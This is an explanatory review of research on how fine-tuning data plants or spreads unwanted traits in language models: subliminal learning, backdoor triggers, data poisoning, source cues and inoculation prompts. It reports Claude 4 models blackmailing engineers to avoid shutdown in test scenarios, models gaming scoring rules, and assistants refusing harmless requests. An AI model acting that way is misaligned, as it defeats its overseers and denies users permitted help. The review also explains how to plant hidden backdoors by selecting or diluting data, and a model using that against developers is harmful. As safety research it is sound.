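1. Adding Δ changes the teacher's scores for the next token by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each part of the vector.
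2. The teacher's probabilities then change by about ΛJΔ, where Λ is a matrix that converts small changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities.
3. The student's first training step, averaged over many tokens, points along JᵀΛJΔ. Chen and colleagues write this as FΔ, where F is called the Fisher information matrix.

The first step therefore can't lead away from the trait, at least to this approximation. The overlap between the step and the trait is ΔᵀFΔ, which equals the variance of the score changes JΔ under the student's starting probabilities. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if the trait has no effect on the numbers. If the student were a different model, the first J in the formula would no longer match the second, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

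The formula also helps explain why experiments usually need tens of thousands of lists. The step points along FΔ, not Δ, because training responds most to the parts of the trait that strongly affect the numbers. Repeated steps also recover the weaker parts, but they amplify the random noise in the sampled numbers. When Chen and colleagues gave the student the teacher's full probabilities at each position, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the trait almost exactly. With only the sampled numbers, the student fell well short of that even after tens of thousands.

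If the true share of numbers beginning with 7 is 10%, sampling noise typically moves the observed share in a sample of 900 numbers by about one percentage point, which is as much as the dial changes the share. Reducing this error to 0.1 percentage points takes 90,000 numbers.

Blank and colleagues found good evidence that something like the dial exists in two open models. They measured the average change in the teacher's internal activity caused by an instruction such as "You love cats". When they removed that change while the teacher wrote its numbers, the preference almost stopped passing to the student. When they added the change without the instruction, the preference still passed. The student learned a change in a similar direction, and undoing the student's change removed more than half of its preference.

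The strength of this internal change also helped predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, if the researchers could make a model prefer an animal by adding the change directly, a student also tended to learn that preference from numbers. In Qwen, neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

### How fragile subliminal learning is

In open models, subliminal learning depends heavily on the training method. Blank and colleagues found the effect with LoRA, but not in any of three models when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the rank of the LoRA matrices also matters. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, with weaker transfer at lower and higher ranks.

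The trait also tends to be limited to the prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and placed a short introduction before each training prompt. The introduction identified the model as Qwen or ChatGPT, or was left empty. The next table shows how often the fine-tuned models mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal, for LoRA at rank 8.

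| Introduction in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| None | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

The fairest comparison is within each column, because the introduction itself affects how often a model chooses wolves. In each column, the student trained with the matching introduction has the highest rate, and the other two have similar rates. Almost none of the learned preference carried over to a different introduction.

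These limits may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably produced subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains them. Developers therefore have some reason for concern when they fine-tune a model on the output of another copy of that model. But subliminal learning isn't needed to explain the goblins, since the word itself was in the fine-tuning data.

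### Selected random numbers

A preliminary result from November 2026 suggests that the numbers don't need to come from a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used an ordinary random number generator to write replies to 19,990 number prompts. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on all the replies hardly changed its favourite animals.

Long and Paulo then estimated how much each number in the replies would push the model towards answering "elephant" instead of one of 16 other animals. They trained new copies of the original model on the same lists but left some numbers out of the loss, so the models still read those numbers but didn't learn to predict them. When they left out the 27% that pushed hardest away from "elephant", the share of "elephant" answers rose to 80%, from 17% in the untuned model. Leaving out the 27% that pushed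 hardest towards "elephant" reduced the share almost to zero. Leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect.

The most likely explanation is that learning to predict any number slightly changes the model's answers about animals, and that these changes cancel out when the numbers are random but not when they are selected. Leaving out different tenths of the ranking changed the elephant rate steadily, from 1% at one end to 50% at the other, so the effect doesn't come from a handful of special numbers. Long and Paulo say they aren't sure why the method works.

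It works much better for some animals than others. "Cat" answers rose from 2% to 54%, but "snake", "dragon" and "orangutan" answers each reached only 6% to 8%, and the share of "polar bear" answers barely changed. The useful numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with a different random seed or data order.

The method needs the model's own gradients to choose the numbers, so a developer who deletes data for unrelated reasons is very unlikely to make such a selection by accident. Even a ranking calculated from the untuned model raised "elephant" answers only to between 25% and 28%. But someone who wanted to influence a model could do it by removing examples, and the remaining data would contain nothing suspicious.

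### Ordinary human writing

Data can also be unusual for a model without seeming unusual to people. In an appendix to their study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten datasets written mostly by people. These included secure and insecure computer code, good and bad answers to mathematics questions, and general questions and answers. Most contained between 3,500 and 6,000 examples.

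Some models became both incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps, and it made little difference whether the data were good or bad. The researchers had expected the faulty datasets to be the risky ones. A model trained on harmless Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

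Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature, which was active in models trained on bad advice, was not very active here. Misalignment also rose and fell with incoherence. Perhaps fine-tuning made the answers generally erratic, and some happened to be harmful enough for the judge to count as misaligned.

One possible cause is that the human text differed too much from what GPT-4o would have written. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite four of the datasets with as few changes as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance, but the models trained on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. Chandra and colleagues similarly found that small models learned more from another model's solutions than from human ones. Text that looks ordinary to a person can still contain many tokens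 to which the model assigns low probability.

Harmless data had a more worrying effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before fine-tuning, that model had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly because it suggested suicide to people with ordinary problems, or gave insults and reckless instructions that nobody had asked for. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised the score to as much as three times that level without making the model incoherent. The misaligned answers stayed mostly in the areas where they had already appeared, so the data seem to have amplified an existing fault. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and they don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way.

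### Which oddities spread

Many harmless oddities stay local, so it would be useful to predict which ones will spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct test. It proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise, and that this persona also influences its behaviour in other roles. If so, a habit should spread widely when the model learns it in or near the default role, and stay local when the model learns it in a distant one.

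The researchers taught two small models four habits: mentioning goblins, flattery, short reasoning and cheating on programming tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of a habit and one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all. They also measured how far each prompt moved the untuned model's internal activity from its default state.

Habits learned under more distant prompts stayed more local. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. To check whether distance was a cause, the researchers first trained a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would by default, which removed nearly all of the distance. They then taught it the habits under that prompt and measured how much more often each habit appeared there than under other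 prompts. The earlier training reduced this gap from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins.

This fits ChatGPT's mentions of goblins fairly well. Nerdy was also a playful role, and most of the mentions appeared in that role. Their later spread would make sense if OpenAI put the creature-filled answers into its fine-tuning data under ordinary prompts, but the company doesn't say whether it did. The bird names fit too, if GPT-4.1 learned them in its default role.

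Subliminal learning doesn't fit this rule well. The Qwen introduction in the experiments by Nief and colleagues is the model's standard one, so a preference learned under it should have spread to other prompts, but it didn't. The rule may apply only to habits that are visible in the training answers.

Resemblance seems to matter in other settings too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories, and absorb more from characters who resemble them more closely. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the relationship between the rates of unwanted behaviour in two subjects, such as unsafe answers about medicine and about home repairs, followed nearly the same line across model families and sizes when the researchers trained all the weights. A developer could therefore measure this relationship on a small model and apply it to a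 larger one.

That would not have worked for the bird names, which changed GPT-4.1 far more than they changed the open models. It also requires the developer to know which other subject to test, and nobody would think to ask a model trained on bird names about the telegraph. In these experiments, the unusual examples usually made up the whole training set, so the results don't show whether the same oddities would spread from 1% or 5% of a mixed dataset.

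## Behaviour that depends on which source a prompt resembles

Each source in a mixed dataset has its own format, phrasing and topics, so a model fine-tuned on the mixture can learn to answer in the style of whichever source a prompt resembles. For example, it may write code because a question sounds formal, even though the developer wanted code only on request.

Training encourages this dependence on source because the source helps to predict the answer. Suppose 20% of a dataset is bad advice, and all of it comes from one source with a distinctive layout. A model that ignores the layout does best by giving bad advice 20% of the time, which leaves an average loss of −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8, or 0.50, on the choice between good and bad advice. A model that uses the layout can reduce that loss to zero by giving bad advice only when the prompt has that layout.

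As with planted triggers, more clean data from other sources would make the cue less useful but would not correct this. If bad advice made up 5% of the data, ignoring the layout would raise the loss by 0.20 instead of 0.50.

### Models that deny true statements

Developers assemble the data for post-training (all training after pretraining) from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for what happens when a model also learns accidental links between how a chunk's prompts look and the behaviour in its answers.

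When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In 20 tries of each wording, the model said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". The researchers could see no clear pattern in which wordings failed, and they couldn't look for the cause in Haiku's training data.

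They could do this for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers at Ai2 released all of its training data. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training examples paired questions about when somebody had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that rejected the claim. A model can fit these examples equally well by rejecting false claims about inventions, as the developers intended, or by rejecting any question of the form "When did X invent Y?".

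To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of these data. Removing the 250 examples made the models deny fewer true inventions, and so did adding examples that accepted true ones. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The 250 examples were part of a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out that whole dataset also made the model contradict people less in general.

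### Searching for failures and tracing them to the data

Murray and colleagues built two tools for this work. One of them, SURF, searches for failures using only prompts and the model's answers.

1. The researcher describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program picks up to five attributes of prompts, such as "is in Russian" or "is about cars", and a language model writes a prompt that has them all.
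3. The model under test answers, and an LLM judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts. It weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and picks attributes by weight in the next round.

The researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel, each typically generating 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds. The table gives the share of the 75 final prompts that produced each failure.

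| Model | Needless code | Ignoring a user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
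| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These figures show that the leading models of late 2025 had these failures, but not how often ordinary users would meet them, because the search selects prompts that fail. The failures were also fairly stable. When the researchers took 45 of the top prompts from a search, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled each version 100 times, the failure rate was usually still in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models reduced the failures a lot but didn't remove them.

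TURF traces a failure to the training data. A language model first describes each training prompt and response with ten attributes, and the program groups similar prompt attributes. Given a bad answer, TURF finds the attributes that make it bad, looks up the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, and counts how often each prompt attribute occurs alongside them. The suspected trigger is the failing prompt's attribute with the highest count.

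Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. Formal vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

A model can also score lower on a benchmark when the questions look like one of its training sources. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks involve extracting facts from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into a similar layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, hardly changed.

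The problem persisted after later training and in larger models. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often pairs problems in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, with answers that call a program the model can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made Tülu 3 call this program 50% more often and invent its output, even after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the source cues that the researchers measured, though the smallest learned them most consistently.

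Some habits are much harder to trace to particular examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and looked for the ones that caused habits such as using bold type or presenting both sides of a question. For most habits, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10% at random. Refusals were the main exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these habits belong to an assistant character the model had already learned, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. If so, deleting a source can remove a narrow link, like the one between invention questions and denials, but not a habit that many sources support.

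### Correct answers carried into the wrong setting

A sentence's grammar alone can act as a source cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another kind of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. This setup is close to a worst case, because real datasets rarely use a single pattern for each kind of fact.

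Correct training answers can also cause harm if a model repeats them in a setting that merely looks similar. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 examples that encouraged people to keep and share data where this was appropriate, as with research data. On questions about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users, the models' rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

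The researchers had a language model write the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates are probably higher than an accidental match would produce. They found a similar but less contrived effect in Dolly, a widely used set of instructions. From it they picked 391 harmless questions that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Fine-tuning on these made models more likely to discriminate between groups of people, including among job applicants, than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples did.

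Before fine-tuning, a training question and a test question produced almost as similar internal activity in the models as two training questions did. Fine-tuning then shifted that activity in similar directions for both kinds of question. When Bakman and colleagues made the activity for the two kinds less similar during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases, which is good evidence that the similarity helped cause it.

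General safety data did not reliably fix the privacy problem, even when the researchers added 4,000 examples to the original 1,000. Adding 50 good answers to questions about private data brought the rate down to about where it had been before fine-tuning, but it is difficult for a developer to know which 50 to write. The simple calculation with the distinctive layout predicts that the 50 answers would work better than the general data, because only they show the model how to respond to a prompt with the cue.

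### Poisonous fish recipes and insecure code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether clean data removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. They call emergent misalignment "conditional" when it appears only if a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and the other 80% were harmless recipes without fish. The model appeared safe on the usual test questions but not on versions of those questions that mentioned the sea.

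| Subject of the question | Usual version | Version with a fish or sea cue |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% misaligned | 8.7% misaligned |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

Neither the money question nor the boredom question is about cooking, so the model had learned more than "put poison in fish recipes". However, every fish recipe in the dataset was poisonous, which made the cue perfectly reliable. Accidental errors would rarely match a topic so closely. GPT-4.1 also showed some misalignment on the usual questions, which lack the cue, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. That result is in the appendix, while the main text reports no misalignment on these questions at any mixture.

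In a larger experiment, researchers fine-tuned three models on each mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight questions unrelated to programming, either unchanged or with an instruction to write the answer as a string of Python code.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
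| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Diluting the insecure code with ordinary chat repaired the model's behaviour on ordinary questions but did little for questions with a coding cue. Even 10% ordinary chat made GPT-4o look safe without the cue. With the cue, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered its rate of unsafe answers by less than three percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

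In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the data. Their main test had no coding cue, so it might have missed misalignment at lower shares. But they diluted the insecure code with secure code, which has the same cue, so their mixtures may have been safer than mixtures of insecure code and chat.

Later clean training worked much better than dilution. About ten of the roughly 2,400 answers with the coding instruction (0.41%) were misaligned, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none. If the sequence used the original 6,000 insecure programs, about 38% of its data was insecure code, a higher share than in the mixture that produced 22.3% misaligned answers. So the order of the data seems to matter more than the share of insecure code. Perhaps the bad examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the link between the cue and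 misaligned answers until training ends, whereas a later clean phase has no bad examples to reinforce it.

The simple calculation doesn't predict this success, because the chat examples never showed the model how to respond to a coding instruction. Training on chat prompts must have changed its behaviour on coding prompts too. That would make sense if the clean data mostly strengthened a careful character that the model also uses when it writes code. A small fault remained, but the usual questions would be very unlikely to reveal it.

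### Inoculation prompts

Some developers try to control the cue instead of removing the bad examples. During training only, they add an inoculation prompt, which is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction, so that the model stops showing it when the instruction is removed. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the papers that introduced the method, all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent.

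*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less on the usual tests.

An instruction included in the fine-tuning data can become a trigger for the behaviour trained alongside it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on harmful advice paired with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with that one. Some of the increase may come from the model simply following the instruction to be malicious.

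An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues mostly avoids that problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to get trivia wrong and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Before fine-tuning, the model showed almost no misalignment when given this instruction. Afterwards, given the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers on subjects other than trivia 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

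Other triggers are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When given no instruction, most of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. The training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

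Not every trigger results from inoculation, however. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the Hitler persona, but it had raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation. The triggers also depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When the prompt was about a well-known 20th-century person, only that prompt and close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

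Kwon and colleagues found that a model's internal activity predicted which instructions would trigger misaligned answers better than the instructions' wording did. They compared the model's activity under each new instruction with its average activity on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. This suggests that two prompts can be similar to a model without looking similar to a person. The evidence is only correlational and comes from a single model family, but it fits what Bakman and colleagues found.

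Part of inoculation prompting's apparent success may come from testing models without the instruction they had in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary instruction could also stop a behaviour from spreading to prompts without that instruction. Such an instruction can suppress behaviour the developer wants, too. Rewording it many times during training restored the wanted behaviour but increased the unwanted behaviour as well.

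These experiments used small datasets and supervised fine-tuning, and large developers may have better results with reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% with inoculation prompts in realistic reinforcement learning. The models in that study reasoned in writing and learned from their own answers. Both practices seem to help. For example, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning cut misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts failed to contain misalignment in at least one of its reinforcement learning runs.

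### Clean examples that break the link

A more promising approach is to show the model good behaviour under many different prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which 95% of the answers combined a wanted behaviour with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. They paired those answers with the inoculation prompt. They paired the remaining 5%, which were clean, with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

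In all six test cases, putting the inoculation prompt only on the bad examples, rather than on every example, reduced the unwanted behaviour on prompts that didn't ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. The method depends on keeping bad answers out of the clean examples. When the researchers added some, the unwanted behaviour increased substantially, whereas putting the inoculation prompt on some clean answers did little harm.

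The models still misbehaved when the prompt asked them to. To reduce this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour fell roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the answers removed about half of it. Diluting the bad data therefore weakens a cue's effect if the clean examples contain the cue.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in fictional test scenarios where they acted as agents with tools. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had used plain chat without tools. Anthropic added tool descriptions to that training, although the tasks didn't need them, and varied the system prompts. These changes substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the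 users' requests stayed the same.

Clean data don't always have to resemble the setting where the fault appears. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, without using tools. Three million tokens of these chats reduced misconduct in the tool-using tests as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, about 19 times the rate with that step.

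## When adding clean data strengthens a fault

There is good evidence that clean data can leave a fault unchanged or dilute it. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 planted documents to produce a fault, however much clean text surrounded them. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that hides a liking for a person or subject in fine-tuning data. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, and 2,000 of them mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

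Clarke and colleagues also saw clean data weaken a fault, as one would ordinarily expect. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, it gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the 4.8% measured before fine-tuning.

In other experiments, poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed them with clean examples of the same kind. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

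### German answers learned from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, as did the experiment with the owl-loving teacher. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept a reply only if it was a plain list of five to ten integers, so these poisoned examples contain no German words. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

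The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ten everyday questions, such as "Tell me a short story." After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German, even when Michael asked. As the researchers added clean lists, it began to answer Michael in German, and with 100,000 clean lists it did so 72.0% of the time. Other users still got no German answers. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, clean lists raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

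In a second version, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers to Michael was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% again when all were. So replacing the 21,000 clean lists with poisoned ones removed the fault. In a repeat with newly generated data, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the height or exact position of the peak.

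Adding data also adds training steps, which might have explained the first result. The researchers tested this by training the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and it still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists gave at most 4.0% German answers, and these were about as common for names that had never appeared in training as for Michael. The researchers didn't match training steps for the smaller mixtures, but the runs with 30,000 lists also suggest that extra steps weren't the cause, because they all had the same amount of training.

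### Bird names, cheating and handwritten digits

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect without subliminal learning: with the old bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona, with examples of cheating, and in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The next table compares training on the poisoned data alone with training on a mixture.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data alone, with trigger | Mixture, with trigger | Mixture, without trigger |
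|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reading a digit as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The bird-name experiment again used the name Michael as the trigger. The researchers added 20,000 requests from James and Alice to the 600 requests from Michael, which had archaic answers. The clean answers were names from the same Audubon book that are still in use. The figure of 71.9% is probably too high, because the LLM judge was lenient. One of the researchers reread 220 answers from Gemma that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained scattered archaic fragments, but those too appeared only in answers to Michael.

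In the cheating examples, the assistant gamed the stated scoring rule of a harmless task. For example, when asked to define "genetic algorithm" and told that the score depended on the share of technical words, it listed technical words instead of defining the term. Each cheating example included an inoculation prompt, which told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own honest answers to similar tasks, given under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

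A model trained on 970 cheating examples gave 6.7% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt, close to the untuned model's 4.3%. When only 194 of the 970 examples were cheating ones, the rate was 15.7%. One of these answers told a worried relative that button batteries are safe for a four-year-old to swallow. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates a little, but a model trained only on clean examples had a rate of 5.4% by the same method. Every run had the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the difference.

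The digit experiment shows the effect of clean data most clearly. The poisoned examples were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network trained on this data classified 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7s even without the patch, so it had learned to associate the digits themselves, and mostly not the patch, with the label 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, the network relied on the patch and also classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, although the training set contained no poisoned examples of those digits. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered that rate to 6.2%.

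### How clean examples shift the blame to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together. A model can therefore learn to link the trait to either one, and it tends to learn whichever link takes the smaller change. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so adding them makes the trigger a better predictor of the trait than the task is.

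A small calculation illustrates this, with sizes chosen only for convenience. Suppose the task is a strong feature of size 3, because it shapes the whole prompt, while the trigger is a single name of size 1. Ten poisoned examples contain both features and have a target of 1, meaning the full trait. Any clean examples contain only the task and have a target of 0. With coefficients t for the task and g for the trigger, n clean examples and a penalty of 1, the fit minimises

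10(1 − 3t − g)² + n(3t)² + t² + g².

The penalty is 1/9 if the whole trait is attributed to the task (t = 1/3), but 1 if it is attributed to the trigger (g = 1). Without clean examples, the best fit therefore attributes most of the trait to the task. Adding a clean example increases the error of that fit, because the fit predicts the trait in an example that doesn't have it.

| Clean examples | Contribution of the task (3t) | Contribution of the trigger (g) |
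|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

When Michael asks for a short story, the prompt contains the trigger but no list of numbers to continue, so only the last column applies. Adding the clean examples raised the value in that column ninefold, even though the ten poisoned examples stayed the same.

These values agree with the formula that Clarke and colleagues derive for the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger:

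L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n)).

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalty divided by the squared size of the task and of the trigger, respectively, so a = 1/9 and c = 1 in this example. With ten poisoned examples and one clean example that matches perfectly (q = 1), L = 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

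The formula also explains the peak at a middling share of poison. Without clean data, even unlimited poison leaves L at 0.10 in this example. Too little poison also limits L, however much clean data is added, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/nₚ), which is 0.91 for ten poisoned examples and 0.5 for one.

Measurements inside Qwen3-8B support this account, although a language model doesn't literally fit two coefficients. The researchers found the direction in which the German instruction shifts the model's internal activity near its last layers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved the activity slightly in that direction for every user, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others, which was too little to change the model's answers. Training on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones moved the activity 600 units in that direction for Michael, but almost at right angles to it for other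 users. So the model trained only on poisoned lists had learned something about German, but the effect was weak and spread across all prompts.

The regression model explains the results only partly. According to the formula, poison alone should never produce a strong backdoor, yet Gemma answered Michael in German every time after training on 200,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. The formula also leaves out the optimiser. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, though those runs may have been too short.

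### Which clean data have this effect

Clean data can strengthen a fault only if the trigger is absent from that data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. Clean answers that carry the trigger weaken a fault, as when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put clean answers under the inoculation prompt.

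The clean data also have to resemble the poisoned data. In the cheating experiment, the researchers kept the cheating examples, which made up 20% of the dataset, and replaced the clean 80% with common public datasets.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Honest answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
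| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

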